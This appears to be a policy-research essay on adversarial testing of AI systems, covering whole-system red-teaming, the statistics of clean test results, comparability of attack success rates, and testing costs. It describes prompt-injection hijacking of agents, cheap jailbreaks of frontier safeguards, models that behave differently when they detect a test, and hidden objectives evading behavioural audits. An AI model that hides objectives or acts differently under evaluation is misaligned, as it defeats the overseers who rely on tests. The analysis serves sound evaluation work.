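A test of the model alone could not have found this, because part of the fault was in the surrounding software. An ordinary security test might also have missed it, because the software flaws had seemed harmless without the hijacked agent. The case supports the argument for whole-system red-teaming, although it involves a single product and the account comes from its developer. OpenAI had little reason, however, to exaggerate the product's weakness.

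### Weaknesses that products share

One repair by the developer can protect every product only if the products share the weakness. Dziemian and colleagues provide good evidence that they often do. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The scenarios covered very different jobs, so the weakness probably comes more from how language models follow instructions than from any one product.

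The competition also suggests that developers can reduce such weaknesses. The organisers retried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, plus two that had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Companies with agents built on the older model could have made them harder to attack by switching to the newer one, which would probably have cost far less than repairing each product separately.

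Refusal training can sometimes carry over from chat to tools as well. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained small open models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, then checked whether they also stopped making harmful tool calls. In three combinations of model and training method, the models did so while continuing to make harmless calls. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, the training also reduced harmless calls to 80.7%. The pilot ran each combination once, so it shows only that this kind of repair is possible.

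Repairs by developers will probably help most against weaknesses that many products share, and developers should be testing for those already. But a repair reaches the bank only if the bank adopts the new version, and the bank's own fine-tuning may undo part of it. The repair also doesn't fix a database connection that gives the assistant too much access. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that better model training won't be enough, and call for products that limit what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling them.

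### Dividing the work

The obvious compromise is for the developer to test the model and for the company that deploys it to test the integrated system. The developer, which has the specialists and the access, would look for dangerous capabilities, ways around the model's refusals, and weaknesses likely to appear in many products. A bank, for example, would check whether its own assistant leaks account balances, follows instructions in hostile emails or acts without approval.

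This doesn't require the bank to repeat the developer's work. Nothing in the bank's setup makes it the right organisation to test whether the model helps with biological weapons. That would change if the bank connected the model to a laboratory or fine-tuned it on biological data, and the developer's result might then no longer apply.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a modest test that a deployer could run. Its example is a Norwegian public agency that wants to use a language model to guide people on public services. No suitable safety test exists in Norwegian, and writing one with expert-checked answers may be too expensive. With the paper's method, the agency can instead compare candidate models in its own setting, and repeat the comparison whenever the model, instructions or filters change. The results show which candidate is safer for this job, but not whether that model is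 safe enough.

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests a second task for the deployment stage. Red-teamers find out how a system can fail in a real setting, and field tests then show how often it fails in regular use. Only the bank has the customers and records needed for a field test. *Reality Check* is a position paper and reports no trial of this arrangement, but its reasoning is sensible.

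For the division to work, the developer has to tell the bank:

- which version of the model it tested, and which filters were on;
- what instructions, tools, data and computing budget the model had during the test;
- which kinds of attack still succeed, and which risks nobody tested; and
- when it is about to change the model or its filters.

The bank has to tell the developer what it has connected to the model, what the assistant can do without approval, and whether it has fine-tuned the model. It should also report successful attacks, because a fault that looks specific to its own product may affect all the developer's other customers. With Astra, for example, these details matter because a bank that knew only the 29% might reject a model that its filters would have made acceptable. A bank that knew only OpenAI's overall result might give an agent too much freedom.

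The EU's AI Act covers part of this exchange. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models documentation about the models' capabilities and limitations, but the Act's list of required contents doesn't mention adversarial test results. Developers of models with systemic risk must describe their adversarial testing in separate documents, which they give to the authorities on request. The bank could therefore receive everything the Act requires developers to provide and still not know which attacks succeeded.

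Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of working attacks would help criminals. The competition organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave the full collection to the British and American institutes. They published only 95 attacks, none of which had worked on a closed model, but offered to test other systems against their main collection on request. A similar service for deployers would let the bank find out how its assistant performs without seeing the attacks.

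### One model in several products

Settling how far model tests carry over to products requires testing the same model alone and inside several products. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest so far. It compared six leading models used directly with the same models inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. It used four sets of questions on social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Gringras registered the plan in advance and scored 60,112 answers.

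Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which splits a question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points. At least some of that drop came from the test's design, because splitting the questions often removed the multiple-choice answers. Overall, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of question set. Supporters of testing the model once could cite this as some evidence for their view.

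But the averages hid large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Nobody could have predicted both changes from the models' scores alone. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

The study had no attackers, filters or private data, so it can't show whether the same is true of adversarial tests. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software and asks for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. Other studies compare models but not the products built on them. For example, *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) ran seven models through 356 tasks with real tools, all in the same scaffold.

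A better experiment would test one fixed version of a model alone, then inside a bank assistant, a programming agent and a hospital booking system. Testers would have the same goals and the same amount of time in each case. They would need to adapt their attacks to each product, since replaying a fixed set would miss faults like those in ChatGPT Agent. The researchers could then switch the filters, tools and data connections on and off separately to see which changed the result. They would repeat the experiment with several other models.

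If models that resisted attack on their own resisted it about as well in every product, most of the testing could stay with model developers. The case for testing each product would be very strong if products built on the same model differed in robustness as much as different models did in the same product. The answer could also vary by risk. For example, model tests might be good at predicting whether a product will help with weapons but bad at predicting whether it will leak account data.

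National institutes are well placed to do this, because developers already let some of them test models with and without safeguards. They have also worked together on how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats, in a joint international exercise that AISI described in July 2025. They could start by rerunning the 100 Astra scenarios with OpenAI's classifiers switched on, which would take few resources.

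## What a test result proves, and whether it can serve as a pass mark

Suppose the bank's testers send 520 hostile messages to its finished assistant, and it never reveals another customer's balance. A standard has to separate products that pass from those that fail, so people who want robustness standards to include adversarial testing have to decide, partly by arithmetic, whether this result is good enough.

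### What a clean result shows

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out that arithmetic in a preprint from July. Let p be the assistant's true failure rate, meaning the share of such messages that would get a balance out of it. The assistant withstands a single message with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent, so that the result of one gives no hint about the next, it withstands all n of them with probability

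(1 − p)^n.

An assistant that fails on 1 message in 100 would withstand all 520 messages only about 0.5% of the time. One that fails on 1 in 1,000 would withstand them all 59% of the time, so a clean result would not be surprising.

The testers can work out what the clean result rules out by finding the failure rate, p, that would produce such a result only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0057, so they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If criminals sent the assistant 10,000 similar messages a year, a rate of 0.57% would mean about 57 leaks.

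A standards committee would do the calculation in reverse, choosing a failure rate to exclude and then working out how many clean trials to require so that a product with that rate had less than a 5% chance of passing. It would need 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | In 2,100 trials | In 100,000 trials | Trials needed to bring the chance below 5% |
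|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | Under 0.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight widely used test sets. The largest has 2,100 items, and seven of the eight have at least the 299 needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. Existing sets are therefore large enough to rule out common failures but far too small to rule out very rare ones. A model that gave useful help with a pathogen in 1 of every 100,000 hostile requests would almost certainly show no failures on any one of them. Nobody has good measurements of how rare such failures are, and Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is this rare.

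How persuasive a clean result is also depends on what else could have produced it. If one assistant fails on 1% of messages and another on 0.5%, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 messages without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, still a twofold difference, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result barely helps to tell them apart.

How much evidence a regulator should demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator might initially think a product is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that releasing an unsafe product is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, that regulator should ask for 915 trials without a failure if the unsafe product would fail 1 time in 100, but 92,097 if it would fail 1 time in 10,000.

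A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the product can fail in that way, while no number of clean trials can prove that it can't. But a rule that any failure means rejection would punish banks that test thoroughly. An assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure and almost no chance of getting through 10,000, so a bank would be more likely to pass if it tested less. The standard has to fix the number of trials, or allow more failures as the number grows.

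### Trials that count for less, or more, than they seem

The prompts in a test set are rarely independent. Hostile prompts are often rewordings of a smaller number of templates, so an assistant that withstands one version will probably withstand the others. Suppose the 520 prompts come in families of 25, with a fairly weak correlation of 0.1 within each family. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, which is 3.4, so the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but any such similarity makes a clean result more likely.

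Developers can also leave it unclear what they counted. According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model said that 4 out of 328 test prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. From that result, the estimated share of such prompts that can produce a harmful answer is between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those answers were harmful. That number would have been closer to the risk users face, because they receive individual answers.

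Trials are harder to count in red-teaming. If a red-teamer sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, the messages are not independent, so they count as one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning without using the first tester's findings. A bank that counted every message as a trial would make its sample look 100 times as large as it was.

One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a team's campaigns break 90% of unsafe assistants and only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to break the bank's assistant, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable assistant as for an unsafe one. If unsafe assistants fail 0.1% of fixed prompts and acceptable ones fail 0.05%, the bank's assistant would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure for equally strong evidence.

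Now suppose the campaigns break 90% of unsafe assistants and 90% of acceptable ones. The bank can't tell from the team's success or failure which kind it has, because the team is equally likely to succeed against either, although a successful attack might reveal a fault worth fixing. A test can therefore have a high attack success rate and still be useless for separating acceptable products from unsafe ones.

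These percentages are illustrative. Testers can estimate the real value of the first by attacking a reference model known to have the weakness (a positive control). Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The second percentage is harder to estimate because testers need a model they already know is acceptable. If the model under test behaves better when it detects a test, the positive control will make the campaign look more reliable than it is.

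Even many independent trials support a claim only about attacks like those tested. Kaur compared two well-known sets of hostile prompts with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the prompts resembled each other more than three times as much as they resembled the messages. This is unsurprising, since most users aren't attackers. Comparing the prompts with real attacks would be more useful, but no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist.

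The formula is old and uncontroversial, as Kaur acknowledges. The paper's estimates of how far current tests fall short deserve more caution. The paper has one author, assumes failure rates instead of measuring them, and puts eight test sets on one scale, although one measures unnecessary refusals and another is a multiple-choice quiz. Its limit of 100,000 feasible trials is also an assumption, and cheap automated testing might raise it.

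### When testers choose the next case as they go

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tester can sometimes learn more from one adaptive campaign than Kaur's rule suggests. The method treats testing as a series of bets. For the credit-scoring classifier, the tester might suspect that it handles applications from self-employed people badly. She draws one such application at random and bets that the classifier falls short of the required accuracy for that group. She can then pick another group based on the result, and stop whenever she likes.

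The payouts are set so that no betting strategy makes money on average if the classifier meets the required accuracy in every sizeable group. A tester who starts with £1 then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If she reaches it, she has good evidence that the classifier misses the required accuracy in at least one of those groups. In some of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 20 cases were enough to reach a conclusion.

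A pass is harder to interpret. It shows general robustness only if the tester's strategy would eventually have found any weak group that existed. Otherwise, it shows only that this tester found nothing. The method also checks average performance in groups above a chosen size, so it would miss a fault that only one strange message in a million could trigger. It would suit a standard for credit scoring much better than a test of whether an AI system will help with weapons.

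### When two attack success rates are comparable

A pass mark also has to mean the same thing for different products. If two banks' assistants both withstand 96% of attacks, customers will assume they are about equally hard to attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often can't support such comparisons.

They set two conditions. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Second, each rate must validly measure its quantity, so the test requests must be harmful and the scoring must correctly identify successful attacks.

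A published study of a Llama 2 model broke the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack method and 31% for an older one, and concluded that the new method was more effective. But the new method had 392 tries at each harmful goal, while the older one was scored on a single answer. If an attack works 1% of the time on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is

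1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

The same weakness can therefore produce a success rate of 1% or 98%. The new method may still have been better, but the two numbers don't show that it was.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested a smaller Llama 2 model without any attack method, sending it 160 harmful requests as written. They counted a request as successful if any of 50 tries worked, and 83% succeeded. An earlier study tried each of the same requests once and reported 31%. The settings and scoring were not identical, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference.

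A standard that limits the bank to a 5% attack success rate therefore has to specify how many tries each attacker gets. The right number depends on the product. A small number can be reasonable for a bank that locks an account after five suspicious messages, but not for a model that anyone can download, because attackers can try as many times as they like.

The second condition often fails in the scoring. Testers commonly use another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and its mistakes may differ from one product to another. Suppose attackers succeed against two assistants half the time. For the first, the judge flags 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is (76 + 16) / 2 = 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of the successful attacks and 30% of the failed ones, so the measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time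 in both cases, but the first assistant looks much safer.

Changing the judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

Sometimes the test requests are flawed. The 160 requests were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten on political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

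Using the same test for every product doesn't make the results fully comparable, because the judge can make different mistakes on different products. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each product, which in practice means having people check a sample of its verdicts. Classifiers are easier to compare, because testers usually know the right answer for each input. *Lost in Vagueness* mentions RobustBench, a project that already standardises adversarial tests across models.

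### Who chooses the number

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) requires a robustness assessment to specify what is being assessed, what behaviour it must maintain and how well, and the test conditions. For the bank, a complete requirement might be that the assistant, with its filters on, reveals a stranger's balance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks by someone with an ordinary account and 20 tries.

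The AI Act supplies no such number. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes that the provider declare one and justify it, using the formula

required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop).

If the bank's technical documents claim that the assistant withstands 98% of attacks, and the bank declares that a drop of two percentage points is tolerable, the assistant has to withstand 96%. The pass mark also cannot fall below a floor, which is a minimum for the whole field taken from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. Unless the floor is demanding, a bank can lower its pass mark by claiming less. With a floor of 90% and the same tolerance, a bank that claimed 91% would only have to reach 90%. Most of the protection therefore depends on the floor, which somebody other than the bank has to set.

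*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the acceptable failure rate as a public decision that an authority must make before engineers start testing. It compares this to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for faster travel. It also cites aviation, where the accepted rate is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Aviation also shows why choosing a number isn't enough. By Kaur's arithmetic, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in a billion by testing alone would take about 3 billion clean trials. Aircraft makers rely heavily on what they know about materials, parts and how they break. Nobody understands the inside of a large language model well enough to argue for its reliability in a similar way.

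Errors in the testing software can spoil a result even when everyone agrees on the number. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own software for checking whether safety benchmarks measure what they should. On two benchmarks, one type of altered question never reached the part of the software that scored the model, so the model would have appeared perfectly stable. In another case, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. They introduced a third error while fixing an earlier one.

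None of these errors was visible in the final scores. The study covered two small models and five benchmarks, so it can't show how common such errors are. But an inspector who sees only that the bank's assistant scored 96% can't find them, which is a good reason for a standard to require the raw records as well.

### How long a pass lasts

A test result gets less reliable with time. The bank's 96% measures how its assistant did against the attacks testers knew about when they ran the test. Criminals can then study the product and change their methods, and the certificate isn't updated to reflect this.

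Public test sets also become less useful over time because developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. The model's score then rises even if it is no harder to attack in other ways. It may have learned to refuse certain wordings without getting better at recognising harmful requests. Kaur therefore wants developers to report a model's performance against both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of attack, and independent bodies to keep some test sets private.

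*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends combining fixed benchmarks with adversarial tests that evaluators keep up to date. It also recommends recording who ran each test, what access they had and how they dealt with conflicts of interest.

Updating the test makes results harder to compare over time. If the assistant withstands 96% of attacks in 2027 and 93% in 2028, it may have become weaker or the attacks stronger. A standard could handle this by using two sets of attacks, an unchanged one to track the assistant from year to year and a private, regularly updated one to decide whether it passes. The certificate would expire after a fixed time, or sooner if the bank changed the model, gave the assistant new tools or learned of a successful attack. A yearly retest would fit reasonably well with the security testing that EU banks already have to do.

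### What outside behaviour cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs, can't show that it has no hidden objective. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour in some situations but doesn't show during testing. They do accept behavioural tests as evidence for limits on bias and for specified kinds of robustness, and as proof that a model has a capability.

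Their reason is that a model that conceals an objective throughout a test leaves the same record as one without a hidden objective. In Kaur's terms, both models pass with the same probability, so a pass isn't evidence for either possibility. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish them.

Seth and Sankarapu call the wider problem the "audit gap", the difference between the access to a model that testers would need to produce the evidence a law requires and the access that independent testers can usually get. The lowest level of access lets testers send the model messages and read its replies. Higher levels let them study the developer's documents, the model's internal activity or its full parameters and training data.

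The researchers applied this idea to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They rated Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, highest because most of what it tests is specific and measurable. They judged that controlled access for outside testers could narrow the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, but that current tools could not close it for California's SB 53. These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and the researchers checked only four of the 21 against the original legal texts.

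SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assessed catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu infer that developers must therefore be able to show that certain dangerous properties are absent. That inference is debatable, because a developer could describe its assessment honestly and admit what it had failed to establish. Article 55 likewise requires testing and risk reduction, but not proof that a model has no hidden objective.

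Seth and Sankarapu want to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of, for example, deception. Another alters that activity at one point to see how the output changes, and a third compares the model before and after safety training. In one study they cite, probes detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but they needed access that independent testers normally lack. Such tests are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but can't yet be run in full on the largest ones.

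One objection the paper answers is that better behavioural tests could support a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators accept probabilities for aircraft and medical devices, so they could accept them for AI. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how aircraft and medical devices can fail, and that frontier AI has no such limits. Their reply is convincing for a powerful agent with internet access, but less so for the bank's assistant, because the bank decides what the assistant can read and do.

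Evidence from inside the model could be just as misleading. A probe might detect something that merely accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model to satisfy the probe. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal. They would look for agreement among all three methods, and if trials went badly, governments would have to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove. The methods are immature, so governments should probably narrow those claims now.

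A third reply is that nobody needs to know a model's objectives if the safeguards around it prevent serious harm, an approach researchers call AI control. Seth and Sankarapu answer that control works only while the safeguards hold and doesn't establish whether the model itself is safe. But control may be enough for the bank. If the assistant can't send money without an employee's approval, testers can attack the approval step and count how often an unauthorised payment gets through. That is an ordinary robustness test, and it can have a pass mark. Control protects much less when anyone can download the model and run it without the safeguards.

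Legislators may have chosen to regulate the process because they knew that complete verification was impossible. Many laws ask for documented risk management, testing and incident reports, as laws in other fields do. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate. If so, their complaint is about laws that treat those documents as proof of safety.

They say they would revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives from behaviour alone, or if evidence from inside the model proved no better than well-designed behavioural tests. They would also reconsider if oversight bodies accepted evidence about a developer's process as enough support for claims that catastrophic risks were absent.

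### Pass marks and duties to report

A standard can set a pass mark for an adversarial test only when the failure is common enough to measure, testers agree on what counts as a failure, and the same procedure gives comparable results for different products. The table applies these conditions to the main kinds of result.

| Result | Can it carry a pass mark? | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
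| A classifier keeps its decision when an input changes within a stated bound | Yes | A minimum share of inputs for which testers can show this |
| An assistant withstands a defined set of attacks | Yes, for failures common enough to count | A maximum failure rate, with fixed numbers of trials and tries, checked scoring and an expiry date |
| A red team that adapts finds no serious fault | Only in part | A minimum standard for the team and its time; repair and retesting of any fault it finds |
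| A model shows a dangerous capability | As a trigger for safeguards | Stronger protection above a set score, and a report to the regulator |
| A model has no very rare but catastrophic failure | No | Testing, a report of the failure rate that the test can rule out, and other evidence |
| A model has no hidden objective | No | Testing and reporting, with separate pass marks for the controls around the model |

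The first two rows cover most of what the bank needs. It could probably run 3,000 varied attacks on its assistant. If the attacks were independent and none succeeded, that would be enough to rule out a leak rate of 1 in 1,000. China's pass rates show that a government can enforce a numerical pass mark for this kind of test.

When an adaptive red team does the testing, the standard can set requirements for the test more easily than for the result. It could require a team able to imitate organised criminals, four weeks of work, and a positive control that the team must be able to break. If the team reproduced a serious fault, the bank would have to fix it and test again. If the team found nothing, the bank would have met its duty to test but wouldn't have shown that the assistant was secure against everybody.

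The last two rows include some of the dangers that lead people to want special rules for frontier models. A standard can specify how to test for them and what to report, but a clean result can't currently prove that a model is safe. For the rarest harms, the measurable standards that Senator Cantwell wants from NIST would probably have to cover safeguards and procedures, because testers could not measure the harms directly.

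A duty to report can still be demanding. Kaur suggests that developers publish the number of independent trials, the number of failures, how much evidence they required from a clean result, the highest failure rate consistent with the result, and how the test performed on a positive control. A regulator learns far more from reading that the failure rate could be as high as 1 in 174 than from reading that testers observed no harmful answers. The regulator or the developer still has to decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to release the model.

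Better methods could move more results into the first two rows. According to Kaur, one way is more sensitive scoring. If testers counted partly harmful answers as well as fully harmful ones, they would have more failures to measure, but someone would have to show that the partial failures predict the serious ones. Kaur also says the limit on rare failures would move if an adaptive method could find them with far fewer trials than random testing needs.

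*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test request is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from a small set of requests to the much larger number a model will receive in use. This could give regulators an estimate of failures too rare to appear in the test. But the method assumes that future requests will resemble past ones, which is reasonable for ordinary customers but doubtful for attackers looking for something new.

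*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to calculate a lower limit on a model's failure rate. Ordinary sampling usually puts this limit at zero, because harmful answers are so rare that none turns up. The proposed method steers the search towards harmful answers while keeping the calculation rigorous, so the limit can rise above zero. This would help a regulator prove that a model fails too often, but it would do less to prove that a model is safe, because that depends on the upper limit.

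Regulators might also have to withdraw some pass marks that were once sound. If future models become better at detecting tests and behave differently during them, even a test of common failures would be weaker evidence of how the product behaves in use.

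## Who would do the testing, what it costs and what harm it can cause

A standard can require the bank to undergo 3,000 varied attacks or four weeks of red-teaming only if someone can do the work at a price the bank can pay. There is little public information about who could do it or what they would charge. Officials have estimated the overall cost of the EU's AI Act to companies, but the main estimates don't include a separate figure for adversarial testing. Companies that commission expert testing campaigns on frontier models rarely publish what they paid.

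### What one test costs

Automated runs are cheapest. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 through a simulated network attack for $85, which covered only the model's output because the simulation already existed. For a product like the bank's assistant, the available prices come from companies that sell testing. Aona, an AI security vendor, says a single red-teaming engagement of two to four weeks costs AU$15,000 to AU$80,000, depending on the scope, the model's complexity and the number of attack types.

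The price of an official outside assessment is clearer. BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what BSI, a British certification company, plans to charge under the AI Act once the authorities have designated it as an assessor. It would charge €4,356 a day, for at least three days, to review a system's technical documents and, where necessary, its data and model. An audit of the provider's quality management would cost €2,390 a day. A small company with one site that needed three days of review and five of auditing would pay about €34,300, including the application fee and the lowest annual fee, or about €29,100 after its discount.

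Most of that money pays for reading documents. Annex VII of the Act requires the assessor to run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate, which would take more days. The bank would pay none of these fees for its credit-scoring classifier, because it can assess that system itself.

Nobody seems to have published the full cost of an expert testing campaign on a frontier model. Ten specialists working for twelve weeks at BSI's higher daily rate would cost about €2.6 million, before any computing costs. Twelve weeks is a reasonable length, since OpenAI spent six months evaluating GPT-4 before release (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024, *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*).

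| Work | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One automated run through AISI's simulated network attack | About $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 | Actual running cost, without the cost of building the simulation |
| Two to four weeks of outside red-teaming of a product | AU$15,000 to AU$80,000 | One vendor's marketing page |
| Shortest BSI review of a system's documents, data and model | €13,068 | Published price list |
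| Ten specialists attacking a frontier model for twelve weeks | About €2.6 million | Illustration at BSI's daily rate |

A cheap test can still be worth having. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to get past the safeguards of four frontier models and obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The attempt failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but succeeded on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. That figure covers only the attack, and the research behind it probably cost much more. But when a fault is so cheap to exploit, a modest test before release has a fair chance of finding it.

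### The official estimates

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it considered setting requirements for every AI application but chose to cover only high-risk ones, partly to limit costs. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total compliance cost at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or at most 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verification could add another 2–5%. Industry and public authorities supported the narrower scope, while citizens and civil society were more likely to object.

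The European Commission estimated that, for a single application, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance would cost €3,000 to €7,500. The study behind these figures also included a much higher estimate, which DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports as 17% of investment, or about €30,000 a year for an average AI product. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS, the research centre that led the study, explains that the 17% applies only to companies that do none of the required work already. Most companies at least check that their systems are accurate, so their extra costs would be lower.

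The Center for Data Innovation applied the 17% to all AI investment and estimated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS called this grossly exaggerated, because its study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The criticism is fair for the Act itself. If a rule covered every system, however, the €30 billion figure would be close to CEPS's own upper limit, although it includes documentation, human oversight and much else besides testing.

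The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of quality management. CEPS estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. Commission staff left these costs out of the official estimate because most AI companies already had such systems. They told Wired, for its article *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), that including the costs would be "misleading". A bank may already have such a system, but a start-up with six employees is less likely to have one.

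A lack of harmonised standards raises the cost further. In November 2025, a Commission staff paper sent to the Council of the European Union estimated that companies would pay 34% more on average to comply without them, or €68 million to €204 million a year in total. The percentage comes from a survey in which 40% of respondents gave no figure and seem to have been counted as expecting no increase. Excluding them would raise the average to about 57%, so the official figure may be too low, though the companies that answered had an interest in a high one.

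### What a testing duty might cost

The same staff paper allows a rough estimate of how many companies a broad duty would cover. It starts with the 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI. It assumes that a third of them also develop AI and that a tenth of those developers have a high-risk system, which gives 7,425 companies. The number could be too high because some of their systems may be exempt, or too low because it leaves out very small companies and because a developer with several products is more likely to have at least one that is high-risk.

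Suppose each of these companies has one system and pays for ten person-days of adversarial testing a year. For the narrow duty, suppose ten developers each release two frontier models a year, and ten specialists run the twelve-week campaign on each model. In both cases, suppose each tester charges BSI's daily rate of €4,356 and works 200 days a year.

| Duty | Person-days a year | Cost a year | Full-time testers |
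|---|---|---|---|
| 20 frontier models, 600 days each | 12,000 | €52 million | 60 |
| 7,425 high-risk systems, 10 days each | 74,250 | €323 million | About 370 |
| 7,425 high-risk systems, 600 days each | 4,455,000 | €19.4 billion | About 22,300 |

On these assumptions, a modest testing duty for all high-risk systems costs about six times as much as a thorough one for frontier models. It would be a large addition to the Commission's estimate of €100 million to €500 million for everything else the high-risk rules require. The testing estimate leaves out repairs, retests and computing, and the cost would triple if companies had three high-risk systems each.

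No government has proposed anything like the last row, which is the scenario people fear when they say a broad duty would overwhelm the supply of testers. A more realistic worry is whether Europe has 370 suitable people to spare, and whether ten days is long enough to find anything important. Ten days may be enough for the credit-scoring classifier, because the bank already has the data and knows how fraudsters behave. An agent with access to payments would probably need longer.

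### Who is available

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of people qualified to do this work. The public competition on hijacking AI agents drew more than 400 people, according to NIST. This suggests that plenty of people can find faults when the organisers supply the targets and rules, but they may not be able to plan a test of a hospital system or write a report a regulator could rely on.

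Official assessors are scarce too. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists delays in designating conformity assessment bodies among the main bottlenecks that led the EU to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. BSI was still waiting to be designated when it published its prices in October 2025.

Governments have trouble recruiting. The 2021 impact assessment expected each EU member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff to supervise the whole Act, or between 27 and 675 across the Union. Many member states have since told the Commission that people with the right skills are scarce and that they have to compete with private employers for them. Even if the higher estimate is right and half of those staff could run adversarial tests, they would fall short of the 370 in the table and have no time for anything else.

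### Choosing between testers

Ee and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argue that outside testers need enough access, independence, expertise and resources. They wrote mainly about dual-use foundation models, but their conditions are also useful for comparing the four kinds of tester a law could choose.

The developer's staff have the best access and usually the most money, and they can begin while the model is still in training. But they aren't independent, and a tester whose bonus depends on an on-time release has a reason to call a fault minor. Ee and colleagues want outsiders to verify developers' claims and find problems the developers missed.

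A paid outside firm is more independent, but the developer picks the firm, pays it and may decide what it can examine. Ee and colleagues would let outside testers choose their own methods and scope. They also want standards for how developers select and pay testers, and for which results testers report and to whom, with a separate body to hold the testers to account. These measures would reduce the problem, but a firm that often delivers bad news could still lose business.

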